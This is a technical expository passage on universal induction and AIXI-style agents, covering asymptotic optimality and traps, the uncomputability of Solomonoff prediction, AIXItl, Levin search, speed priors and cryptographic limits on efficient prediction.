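To learn from its past, AIQI inserts the reward totals it received into its history. A total becomes known only after H cycles, so the agent cannot insert one in every cycle. With H = 3, the total for cycle 10 includes the rewards of cycles 10, 11 and 12. When the agent acts in cycle 13, it can use a history with totals at cycles 1, 4, 7 and 10. In cycle 14 it uses a separate mixture, with totals at cycles 2, 5, 8 and 11.

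Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, suitable settings ensure with probability one that any excess of AIQI's gap over ε shrinks to zero over time. The result does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because AIQI acts partly at random. It does require a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the true distribution of the rewards AIQI will collect in the environment. That distribution depends on AIQI's own policy. A reflective oracle can again supply a suitable class of hypotheses. Unlike AIXI, AIQI does not always learn to act well from a history that another policy produced.

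None of these results limits how long an agent may take to start acting well. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the probability that AIQI follows a particular ten-step detour through random choices alone could be as low as 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. An agent that does nothing for its first billion cycles and then starts Thompson sampling is also asymptotically optimal in mean.

### The price of exploring everything

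In the two worlds described earlier, left gives a reward of 0.5, and right either safely gives 0.9 or ends all reward. In the safe world, an agent that never presses right has a gap of 0.4 forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press right with probability one. The two worlds look the same until it does, so it also presses right with probability one in the world where right is a trap. After that, every policy has a value of zero, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal in that world too.

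The same argument applies to any untried action that might lead either to a lasting improvement or to permanent ruin. Leike sums it up with a line he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

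The conflict disappears if agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, as time passes, an agent that has acted badly can still expect almost as much future reward as one that has acted optimally. In such environments Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the discount factors stay positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Regret is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's, and "sublinear" means that the average regret per cycle tends to zero. With a fixed discount factor the horizon never grows, so an agent has no more time to recover later than at the start, and far fewer environments are recoverable.

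Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike, in his thesis, considers asymptotic optimality the only non-trivial standard that does not depend on the prior. AIXI does not meet this standard, so Leike regards it as a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of prior. It is still an open question what a good standard would be for agents that can make fatal mistakes.

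### The dispute over Occam's razor

The reference machine also determines which hypotheses count as simple. Advocates of universal induction often present it as a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that it provides one, because M's success follows from dominance alone.

He supports this with a theorem about how M can be defined. The usual definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, so every ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. If the coin instead lands on 0 with probability 0.9, a program of ten zeros has a weight of about 0.35 and one of ten ones has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰. Yet across all suitable universal machines, both coins produce exactly the same set of universal priors. The same predictor can therefore be described either with weights that favour shorter programs or with weights that don't depend on length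 alone.

Defenders can draw on two older arguments. One is Sunehag and Hutter's appeal to indifference between the two values of the next program bit. This supports treating program bits as fair coin flips, but only after someone has chosen the machine that determines what the bits mean.

The other argument is that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. If the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more, so almost all hypotheses in an infinite list must have very little weight. Lower semicomputable weights also cannot exceed a constant times 2^(−K), so very complex hypotheses must start with very low weights. This is a good reply to the idea that a universal predictor could treat all hypotheses equally. But the constant can be large enough for any finite number of complicated hypotheses to have the highest weights, and the weights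 in the dogmatic prior satisfy the same bound.

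## Why exact universal prediction cannot be computed

No choice of reference machine makes the universal predictor computable. The reason traces to philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to find formal rules for learning from evidence. Putnam held that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer should be able to carry it out, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

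### The diagonal argument

For any computable predictor of binary sequences, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the symbol with the lower predicted probability. The predictor then never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the correct probability of 1.

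Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s ones in n symbols. If ties go to 0, the construction runs as follows:

| Sequence so far | Forecast for a 1 | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The rule loses at least one bit on every symbol of the simple sequence 010101…. A predictor that keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1 learns this sequence, but the construction then produces 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever, in which each symbol is followed by 0 and 1 about equally often. A predictor that uses the last two symbols learns that sequence too, but fails on another one.

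A program cannot always confirm that a forecast is exactly 1/2, because later digits might still reveal a difference. But it can still prevent convergence if it knows the forecast to within 0.01, because it can then choose a symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 0.51.

A mixture over all computable predictors would succeed on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable itself. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the programs that always return an answer. If f₁, f₂, f₃… were such a list for functions on whole numbers, then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would be computable and always return an answer, but differ from every function on the list.

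Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to avoid this obstacle. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, because that class allows for programs that stop printing. M is a mixture over the class and belongs to it, so the diagonal argument does not rule M out.

M(x) is lower semicomputable, but Sterkenburg proves that the forecast M(x1)/M(x) is not. Suppose a program could approximate these forecasts from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s while the program computes better lower bounds, until it confirms that the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. We would then write a single 0 and start again. The program would always reach this confirmation, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, so M's forecast for another 1 would converge to 1. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which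 M gave a probability below 1/2, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

M's forecasts are only limit computable, and Putnam's argument also shows that no limit computable predictor is universal among all limit computable ones. A machine with a halting oracle, which reveals whether any given program halts, can compute every limit computable predictor. The machine can therefore build a sequence that defeats any given one, and that sequence is itself limit computable. According to Sterkenburg, the same arguments work with stronger oracles at every higher level of computability.

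### Powerful predictors must be complex

A more modest goal is to predict every computable sequence up to a certain complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers computable predictors that predict a single next symbol at each step and may use unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no errors after some point. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

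Legg proves that a predictor must have complexity greater than n − c to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on n or the predictor.

The proof uses the diagonal sequence again. A program can print the sequence that a predictor always gets wrong using only the predictor's code and a short loop that reverses each prediction. If the loop takes c bits, the sequence's complexity is at most c bits more than the predictor's. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n fails on this one, so this sequence must have a complexity above n. With a 50-bit loop, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity above 950 bits.

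The theorem concerns all sequences up to a given complexity, and individual sequences can be much easier to learn. The predictor that always outputs 0 is very simple, but it learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros.

Legg's lower bound is nearly exact, because a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, is enough. Its code contains h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print for ever. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then predicts the next symbol printed by one that agrees with the history. For large enough k, only the programs that print for ever reach k + 1 symbols, so the predictor never waits for a program that has stopped.

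On the toy machine with four programs, h is 3, so after 01 the predictor waits until three programs have printed three symbols. It does not have to determine whether program 110 will ever print again. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes at most about 1,021 bits. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity is therefore information about which programs stop, and no program can calculate h from n.

We cannot find these predictors by mathematical proof either. Legg shows that for all n above some threshold, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do this. The program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits, but its output would have a complexity of about n or more, which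 is impossible for large n. Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the argument requires that the system prove only true statements of this kind. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine.

The sequences that require complex predictors take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches those n symbols. For n = 100, this takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which makes the predictor useless in practice.

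### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies yes-or-no questions by how close a computer can come to answering them. For a quantity such as M(x), the question is whether it exceeds a given fraction q.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | A program always gives the right answer and halts | Is this number prime? |
| Σ₁ | A program can confirm every "yes", but may run for ever if the answer is "no" | Does this program halt? |
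| Π₁ | A program can confirm every "no", but may run for ever if the answer is "yes" | Does this program never halt? |
| Δ₂ | A program's answers settle on the right one after finitely many changes | Is M(xy)/M(x) greater than q? |
| Π₂ | A program with a halting oracle can confirm every "no" | Does this program keep printing for ever? |
| Δ₃ | The answers of a program with a halting oracle settle on the right one | Do these two programs both print for ever, or both stop? |

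Σ₂ is the reverse of Π₂, in that every "yes" can be confirmed instead of every "no", and Δ₄ is like Δ₃ but with a stronger oracle. Computable functions are at level Δ₁, lower semicomputable functions at Σ₁, and limit computable functions at Δ₂.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* places four versions of Solomonoff's prior in this hierarchy:

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
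|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| M, normalised | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| M without programs whose output is finite | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| The same, normalised | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

Removing the missing probability from M by discarding programs with finite output requires knowing which programs will never print again, and no amount of waiting can establish this in general. On the toy machine, it would mean discarding program 110, which would lower the probability of 01 from 3/8 to 1/4 and give another 0 a forecast probability of 1. The new probability of x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n. A computer can approach each sum from below, but the sums fall as n grows and more programs drop out, so the calculation requires one limit inside another.

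Leike and Hutter prove that this version is not limit computable on a specially built reference machine. For each number n, the machine has a program of n + 2 bits that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time program number n in some standard list prints a symbol. The other programs come in pairs with opposite outputs, so they contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones and a zero and to its opposite. The two strings therefore have the same probability if program n eventually stops printing, and their probabilities differ by 2^(−n−2) if it prints for ever. A computer that could approach both probabilities could also approach the answer to whether any given program prints for ever, which is impossible.

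The lower bounds in the last two rows of the table hold only for special machines like this one, but M is uncomputable on every universal machine. If M were computable, its diagonal sequence would be too. M would assign the first t symbols of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), but dominance would keep that probability above a fixed positive number for every t.

### Where AIXI stands

AIXI is not computable on any reference machine either, which Leike and Hutter prove with a diagonal argument. They use an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. If AIXI's policy were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI would never receive a reward there and would learn to expect almost none. But the environment predicts the whole history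 correctly, so its weight would never fall below w, and a different action would always have an expected value of at least w. Once AIXI's own expected value fell below w, its next action would not be the best one, which contradicts its definition.

One of two further difficulties in finding AIXI's exact level in the hierarchy is that two actions may be equally good. Suppose L and R both have a value of exactly 0.5. A computer's estimates might be 0.51 for L and 0.49 for R at one stage, then 0.499 and 0.501 at the next, and the lead could keep changing forever. A rule such as "press L if there is a tie" does not help, because the computer cannot confirm the tie. An exactly optimal policy can therefore be one level higher than the values it compares.

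The difficulty disappears if the agent accepts a policy whose value is always within a small ε of the best. For example, it can keep its provisional choice unless the estimate for another action is ahead by more than 0.01. Because the estimates converge, the agent switches only finitely many times and settles on an action worth at most 0.01 less than the best. The margin must shrink from cycle to cycle so that the losses from all later choices add up to less than ε. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a finite grid.

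The other difficulty is that Hutter's definition of value for an infinite horizon requires the agent to survive for ever. Leike and Hutter call it the iterative definition and compare it with a recursive one, which counts each reward when it arrives. Seen from the start of the agent's life, and leaving out a constant factor, the two values of a policy are

iterative: the limit, as m grows, of Σ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

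recursive: Σ γₖrₖ × ξ(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ), summed over all cycles k.

Both formulas also sum over the possible percepts, and γₖ is the discount factor for cycle k.

Suppose an environment with weight 1/8 gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and none later, and the first discount factor is 1/2. Under the recursive definition, the environment adds 1/16 to the value whether or not it continues, but under the iterative definition it adds 1/16 only if it runs for ever. Computing the iterative value therefore again requires determining whether a program prints for ever.

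The recursive definition also describes the agent's aim better, because an agent using the iterative definition will choose a tiny reward over a reward of 1 if the environment ends after the reward of 1.

If rewards are never negative, every term in the recursive sum is lower semicomputable, so a computer can approach the total from below. The value after a history is this kind of total divided by the probability of the history, which a computer can also approach from below. The ratio is limit computable for the same reason as M(xy)/M(x). These are the levels that are high enough for each agent:

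| Agent | Definition of value | Horizon | Optimal policy | Policy within ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Iterative | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI | Iterative | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI | Recursive | Either | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Agent that knows its environment | Either | Either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

The last row assumes a computable environment that never ends and a computable discount function. The agent has nothing to learn here, but ties between actions can still stop a computer from finding its exactly optimal policy. With a small tolerance ε, the recursive definition gives a limit computable version of infinite-horizon AIXI on every reference machine. Leike and Hutter also constructed a limit computable version of BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to AIXI.

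The known lower bounds are weaker and depend on specially built machines. On one such machine, the agent's observations can encode any number n. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle, while β gives a reward of 1 if program n halts and otherwise ends the environment. The mixture gives this environment so much weight that every policy within 1/9 of the optimum chooses β exactly when program n halts. Computing such a policy is therefore Σ₁-hard, meaning that any method for doing so could be used to decide every Σ₁ question.

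For the iterative definition with discounting, Leike and Hutter change the environment so that each reward after β comes only when program n prints another symbol. Then β is worth 1 if the program prints forever and 0 if it stops printing. On a machine of this type, policies within some fixed ε of the optimum are therefore Π₂-hard, and so not limit computable.

Leike and Hutter (2017) use the recursive definition throughout *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Their abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but their listed lower bound for AIXI is only Σ₁-hardness, which a limit computable policy can satisfy. They do prove that exactly optimal policies are Π₂-hard in some individual lower semicomputable environments. Only the result for the iterative definition with discounting, on a special machine, firmly rules out limit computability for AIXI itself.

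### No way to know when to stop

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. A limit computable function has an anytime algorithm, a program that a user can interrupt at any moment to get a provisional answer.

But no computable rule can determine how long the program must run, even for rough accuracy. Suppose a rule gave, for every history, a running time after which the estimates of M's forecasts were within 0.1 of their true values. A program could then use the rule to compute the estimates and always output the symbol with the lower one. M would give that symbol a probability of at most 0.6 at every step, so its forecasts would not converge to the correct predictions for this computable sequence. This contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

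Sterkenburg questions whether limit computable predictors can be used in practice. A forecaster must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable procedure determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. If no computable procedure determines this, a computer cannot carry out the predictor as a whole. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* likewise concludes that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M.

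A computable stopping rule can still be good enough for many sequences, as Legg's short predictor shows. The diagonal construction has to run the predictor at every step, so its sequence takes longer to generate than the forecasts it proves wrong.

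## What a time limit costs

The simplest computable stopping rule limits a predictor to programs that have at most l bits and answer within t steps. The capped version of the mixture ξ adds up the same terms as before, but only for environments with such programs. A computer can calculate this sum because it never has to run any program for more than t steps. The capped mixture dominates every environment it includes, so it learns to predict all of them.

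A time limit rules out environments that take too long to compute, even very simple ones. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer account of AIXI, gives the example of RSA, an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. "Factor the public key, then decrypt" is a short program, so AIXI could learn to read encrypted messages from very little data. But with a large key, the program would run far beyond any practical time limit, so a time-limited agent could not use it.

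### Searching hypotheses and searching futures

Hutter calculates that AIXI with these caps needs time of the order of

(A × E)^h × 2^l × t

in each cycle, where A is the number of actions, E is the number of percepts and h is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead.

The factor 2^l × t is the computation time needed to search over hypotheses. A 100-bit program is only about as long as twelve characters of text, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe, to run them all for a million steps each. Each extra bit of program length doubles that time.

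The factor (A × E)^h is the cost of searching over futures. With two actions and two percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of branches by four. A computer that checks a billion branches per second would need the following times:

| Cycles ahead | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

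A task can require a large search over hypotheses without a large search over possible futures, or the reverse. A passive predictor looks only one symbol ahead, so it spends nearly all its time on hypotheses. A chess program given the rules and its opponent's strategy has no hypotheses to search, but it still has an enormous number of possible games to consider.

Hutter considers the capped version of AIXI useless in practice, even without the factor 2^l. The agent can match any brute-force search that uses a model of its environment within the caps, but a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

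### AIXItl

Hutter's solution is to search over policies instead of futures. A policy can use shortcuts, such as a rule of thumb for judging chess positions, and store information from earlier cycles. In his agent AIXItl, each candidate policy is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a numerical estimate of the future reward the program would earn under ξ.

A program that exaggerated its own value would always be selected, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overstate their value after any history. The true value is uncomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below. (This requires leaving out the division by the probability of the history, as Hutter does. That probability is the same for every policy.) A program can therefore avoid overstating its value by simulating ξ for a fixed number of steps and reporting only the reward it has found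 so far.

The agent works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it lists all strings of a fixed length, P bits, and checks which of them prove that some program never overstates its value. It keeps those programs.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If a program doesn't finish, the agent gives it a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
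4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. It receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Suppose three programs pass the proof stage and produce these results in one cycle:

| Program | Action | Claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 12 | 20 |
| B | R | 15 | 16 |
| C | None within t steps | 0 | Unknown |

AIXItl presses R because B has the highest claim, although A would earn more.

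Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, with no separate factor for possible futures. For programs of 100 bits and a million steps, this is still about 10³⁶ steps. The agent also runs a proof search once, before the first cycle. The search checks 2^P strings, and each check takes on the order of P² steps, so the total is on the order of P² × 2^P. A proof about a program has to specify that program, so P is usually much larger than l. If P is 1,000, the search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. At 10³⁶ steps per cycle, the agent would have to run for about 10²⁷¹ cycles before the cycles had taken as many steps as the search.

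AIXItl is optimal in a narrow sense. After every history, its highest value estimate is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, runs within t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most P bits that it never overestimates its value. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program, but this ordering compares value estimates, not actual rewards. A strong chess program that doesn't estimate its future reward is assigned an estimate of 0, so it ranks below a weak program with a provable estimate slightly above 0.

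Hutter also notes that some good programs may have no proof within the limit. Another difficulty is that the agent can switch programs in every cycle. One program may start a plan that only it can finish, before another takes over because it now has the highest claim. Hutter compares this to continuing a chess game that someone else started.

Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as the three limits grow. This cannot hold for every individual action, because Leike and Hutter showed that when actions are tied for best, a computer can fail to ever settle on one.

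*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) replaces the time limit with a programming language in which every program halts. Such languages can simulate Turing machines with a time limit, so they allow a larger class of models. By the diagonal argument, they must still leave out some computable environments. A program that always halts may also take far too long to be useful.

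### Levin's universal search

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, you can quickly confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for such problems. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the time, and stops when one of them prints an answer that passes the check.

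One way to divide the time is to work in phases. In phase i, the method runs every program of at most i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps. With just four programs, the schedule starts like this:

| Phase | 0 | 10 | 110 | 111 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

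If only program 110 solves the problem, and it needs 4 steps including the check, the search succeeds in phase 5. By the end of that phase, the search has used 60 steps, compared with 4 for someone who knew the right program.

If a program p solves the problem in T steps, including the check, then Levin search takes at most about 2^|p| × T steps. Restarting the programs in each phase multiplies this bound by at most four. The factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of the best program's time. But the constant can be enormous. If the right program has 30 bits and takes a microsecond, the bound is about 18 minutes, ignoring restarts. For an equally fast 100-bit program, it is about 40 million billion years.

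Researchers still develop search methods that allocate effort according to weights. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) studies a method that in effect starts a new search at every node of a tree of possible moves. Good weights break a difficult task into easier subtasks, and the bound on the total number of steps then depends on the hardest subtask.

### The fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems

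Levin search is no help if checking an answer is as hard as finding it. The obvious way to check the product of two matrices, for example, is to multiply them again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids such checks by searching for proofs. The user supplies any correct program, however slow, and the algorithm divides its time among three processes:

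- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p gives the same answers as the user's program and takes at most tₚ(x) steps on every input x. It adds each such program and its time limit to a list.
- Process B gets 10% and calculates the time limits on the list for the current input. It keeps track of the program with the lowest limit.
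- Process C gets 80% and runs the program that currently has the lowest limit. It runs it for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching to a faster program between rounds if B has found one. It stops when a program finishes.

For any program p with a suitable proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × tₚ(x) + d × (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + c.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its doubling rounds take up to 4 × tₚ(x) steps in total, and C gets only 80% of the time, so the factor is 4/0.8 = 5. Giving C a larger share brings the factor closer to 4 but makes d and c larger. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* gives the factor as just above 1, but Hutter reports that he could not reduce it below 4.

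The algorithm is compared only with programs that have proofs of correctness. This avoids a difficulty from Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program because there is always a faster one. Hutter considers the restriction mild, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-defined problem usually prove that it works.

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter estimates d at 40 × 2^(|p| + |tₚ|), where |tₚ| is the length of the program that calculates the time limit. If the shortest suitable proof has q bits, c is of the order of 80 × 2^q × q². For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps.

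Suppose some unknown program multiplies two n × n matrices in n² log₂ n steps and has a proof of 1,000 bits. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps. Hutter's algorithm becomes faster than the standard method only when the matrices have about 10¹⁰³ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan call methods like this "galactic algorithms" because nobody will ever use them on data found on Earth.

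Being optimal up to a constant is therefore a claim about inputs that grow without limit, and it can hide large differences between methods. A simple alternative to Levin search gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4…. Levin search is itself one of these programs, so the simple method is slower by at most a constant factor, as Hutter points out. But if Levin search were program 1,000, that factor would be about 10³⁰¹.

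Hutter himself warns that even 10⁴² counts as O(1), the notation for a constant. *The New AI* notes that additive constants are usually preferable to multiplicative ones, but either can make universal search infeasible.

### Speed priors

A speed prior does not impose a fixed time limit. Instead, it gives less weight to slower programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it along with a variant of their own:

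S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x, so doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The variant is named after the Levin complexity, Kt, which is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x).

Schmidhuber's version, S_Fast, uses the phases of Levin search. A program contributes 2^(−i−|p|) for every phase i in which it prints x. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as replacing 2^(−|p|) in the formula above with 2^(−2|p|), so length counts twice. The three priors can therefore rank the same programs differently:

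| Program | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 2³⁰ steps | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |
| 35 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |

S_Kt favours the faster program by 32 to 1, while S_Fast favours the slower but shorter one by 1,024 to 1.

Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. S_Fast has a similar property. This is a strong assumption about the world, because it makes slow computations unlikely sources of data. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds that an observer who accepts Schmidhuber's prior should expect almost no further progress in compressing the data.

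**Error bounds.** Suppose a program of L bits prints the first n symbols of a sequence in at most n² steps. S_Kt then gives these symbols a probability of at least 2^(−L)/n², so by the same argument as for M, it makes at most L + 2 log₂ n errors. For L = 100, the limit is 139 errors in a million symbols and 159 in a billion. M's limit is 100 for a sequence of any length. S_Fast also makes logarithmically many errors on such sequences, but its bound contains 2L instead of L.

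For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a bound on S_Kt's errors. It holds if some program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning that for n symbols the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. Over n symbols, S_Kt is expected to make at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows the source, so the expected number of extra errors per symbol tends to zero.

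The same argument fails for S_Fast. A typical series of n coin flips needs a program of about n bits, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. The argument therefore guarantees the series a probability of only about 4^(−n), whereas its true probability is 2^(−n). The bound on extra log loss grows by about one bit per flip, which makes it useless. The three authors suspect that S_Fast has no bound like the one for S_Kt, but they have not proved it.

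**Computing costs.** A computer can calculate both speed priors to within any chosen percentage. Filan and colleagues give these upper bounds on the time:

| Prior | Any string of n bits | Sequence that a program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | Exponential in n | Polynomial in n |
| S_Kt | Doubly exponential in n | Exponential in a power of n |

The difference comes from long programs that run quickly. After k phases of Levin search, the missing part of S_Fast is at most 2^(−k). In S_Kt, programs longer than k bits can still contribute up to 1/(k + 1), so the missing part shrinks much more slowly. S_Fast may require about 100 phases, or 2.5 × 10³² steps, for a typical 50-bit string, while S_Kt may require more than 2,000 phases, or over 10⁶⁰⁰ steps, for a 10-bit string.

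Even the polynomial entry in the table leaves out a large constant factor. If the shortest program that prints the sequence in polynomial time has L bits, the bound for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^(2L). For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

By the diagonal argument, neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for all strings. If one could, a polynomial-time program could generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, which would contradict the logarithmic limit on the predictor's errors.

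A predictor can run in polynomial time if its designer fixes limits on program length and running time in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk in which the allowed program length grows only as fast as log n and the running time stays below a chosen polynomial. There are only about n programs of log₂ n bits, so searching them all takes polynomial time. But the guarantee does not cover sources that need more time than the chosen polynomial allows.

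An alternative to exhaustive search uses the time-bounded universal distribution, which is the output distribution of a universal machine that runs on random bits for at most t steps. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a known method approximately samples continuations of a history from this distribution in time exponential in the history's computational depth. This depth is roughly how many bits shorter the shortest program for the history becomes when the time limit is removed. Whether an efficient method exists for all histories is a question about cryptography.

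## Cryptography and efficient universal prediction

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random string, its seed, into a much longer string that no efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator with a 128-bit seed prints a million bits. The generator's code and the seed together form a program for this output, so the universal predictor M makes at most about 128 wrong guesses, plus a constant for the code, compared with about 500,000 for random guessing.

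The history soon contains everything needed for prediction. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, and each bit of output rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 150 bits usually only the right seed still fits. A predictor that knows the generator and finds the seed can compute all the remaining bits. But trying every seed takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ trials, or 11 trillion years at 10¹⁸ trials per second.

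If the generator is secure, no efficient predictor does noticeably better than guessing. Otherwise someone could distinguish the generator's output from coin flips by running the predictor on a million-bit string and counting its correct guesses. On coin flips, the count is almost always within 2,000 of 500,000. If the predictor guessed 51% of the generator's bits correctly, its count would be around 510,000.

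### When universal extrapolation is possible

The security of such generators depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently.

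Impagliazzo and Levin announced in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990) that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation here means efficiently estimating the probability of each possible next symbol, for almost all histories from any unknown source that runs in a known polynomial time.

One direction follows from the example above. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, and no efficient predictor can extrapolate the output of a secure generator.

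For the other direction, suppose that efficient algorithms can invert every efficiently computable function on typical outputs. Let M_T(x) be the counterpart of M(x) for a universal machine that stops after T steps. The forecast for a 1 after x is M_T(x1)/M_T(x), so the predictor only has to estimate M_T. Doing this directly would mean counting the programs that print x, and there are far too many to try. Impagliazzo and Levin replace the counting with a search:

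1. Choose a random hash function that assigns a T-bit program to each string r of j bits. This gives a random sample of 2^j programs.
2. Look for a string r whose program prints an output that begins with x. The function that takes the hash function and r to the program's output is easy to compute, so by assumption an efficient algorithm can invert it.
3. Find the smallest j for which the search succeeds. M_T(x) is then roughly 2^(−j).

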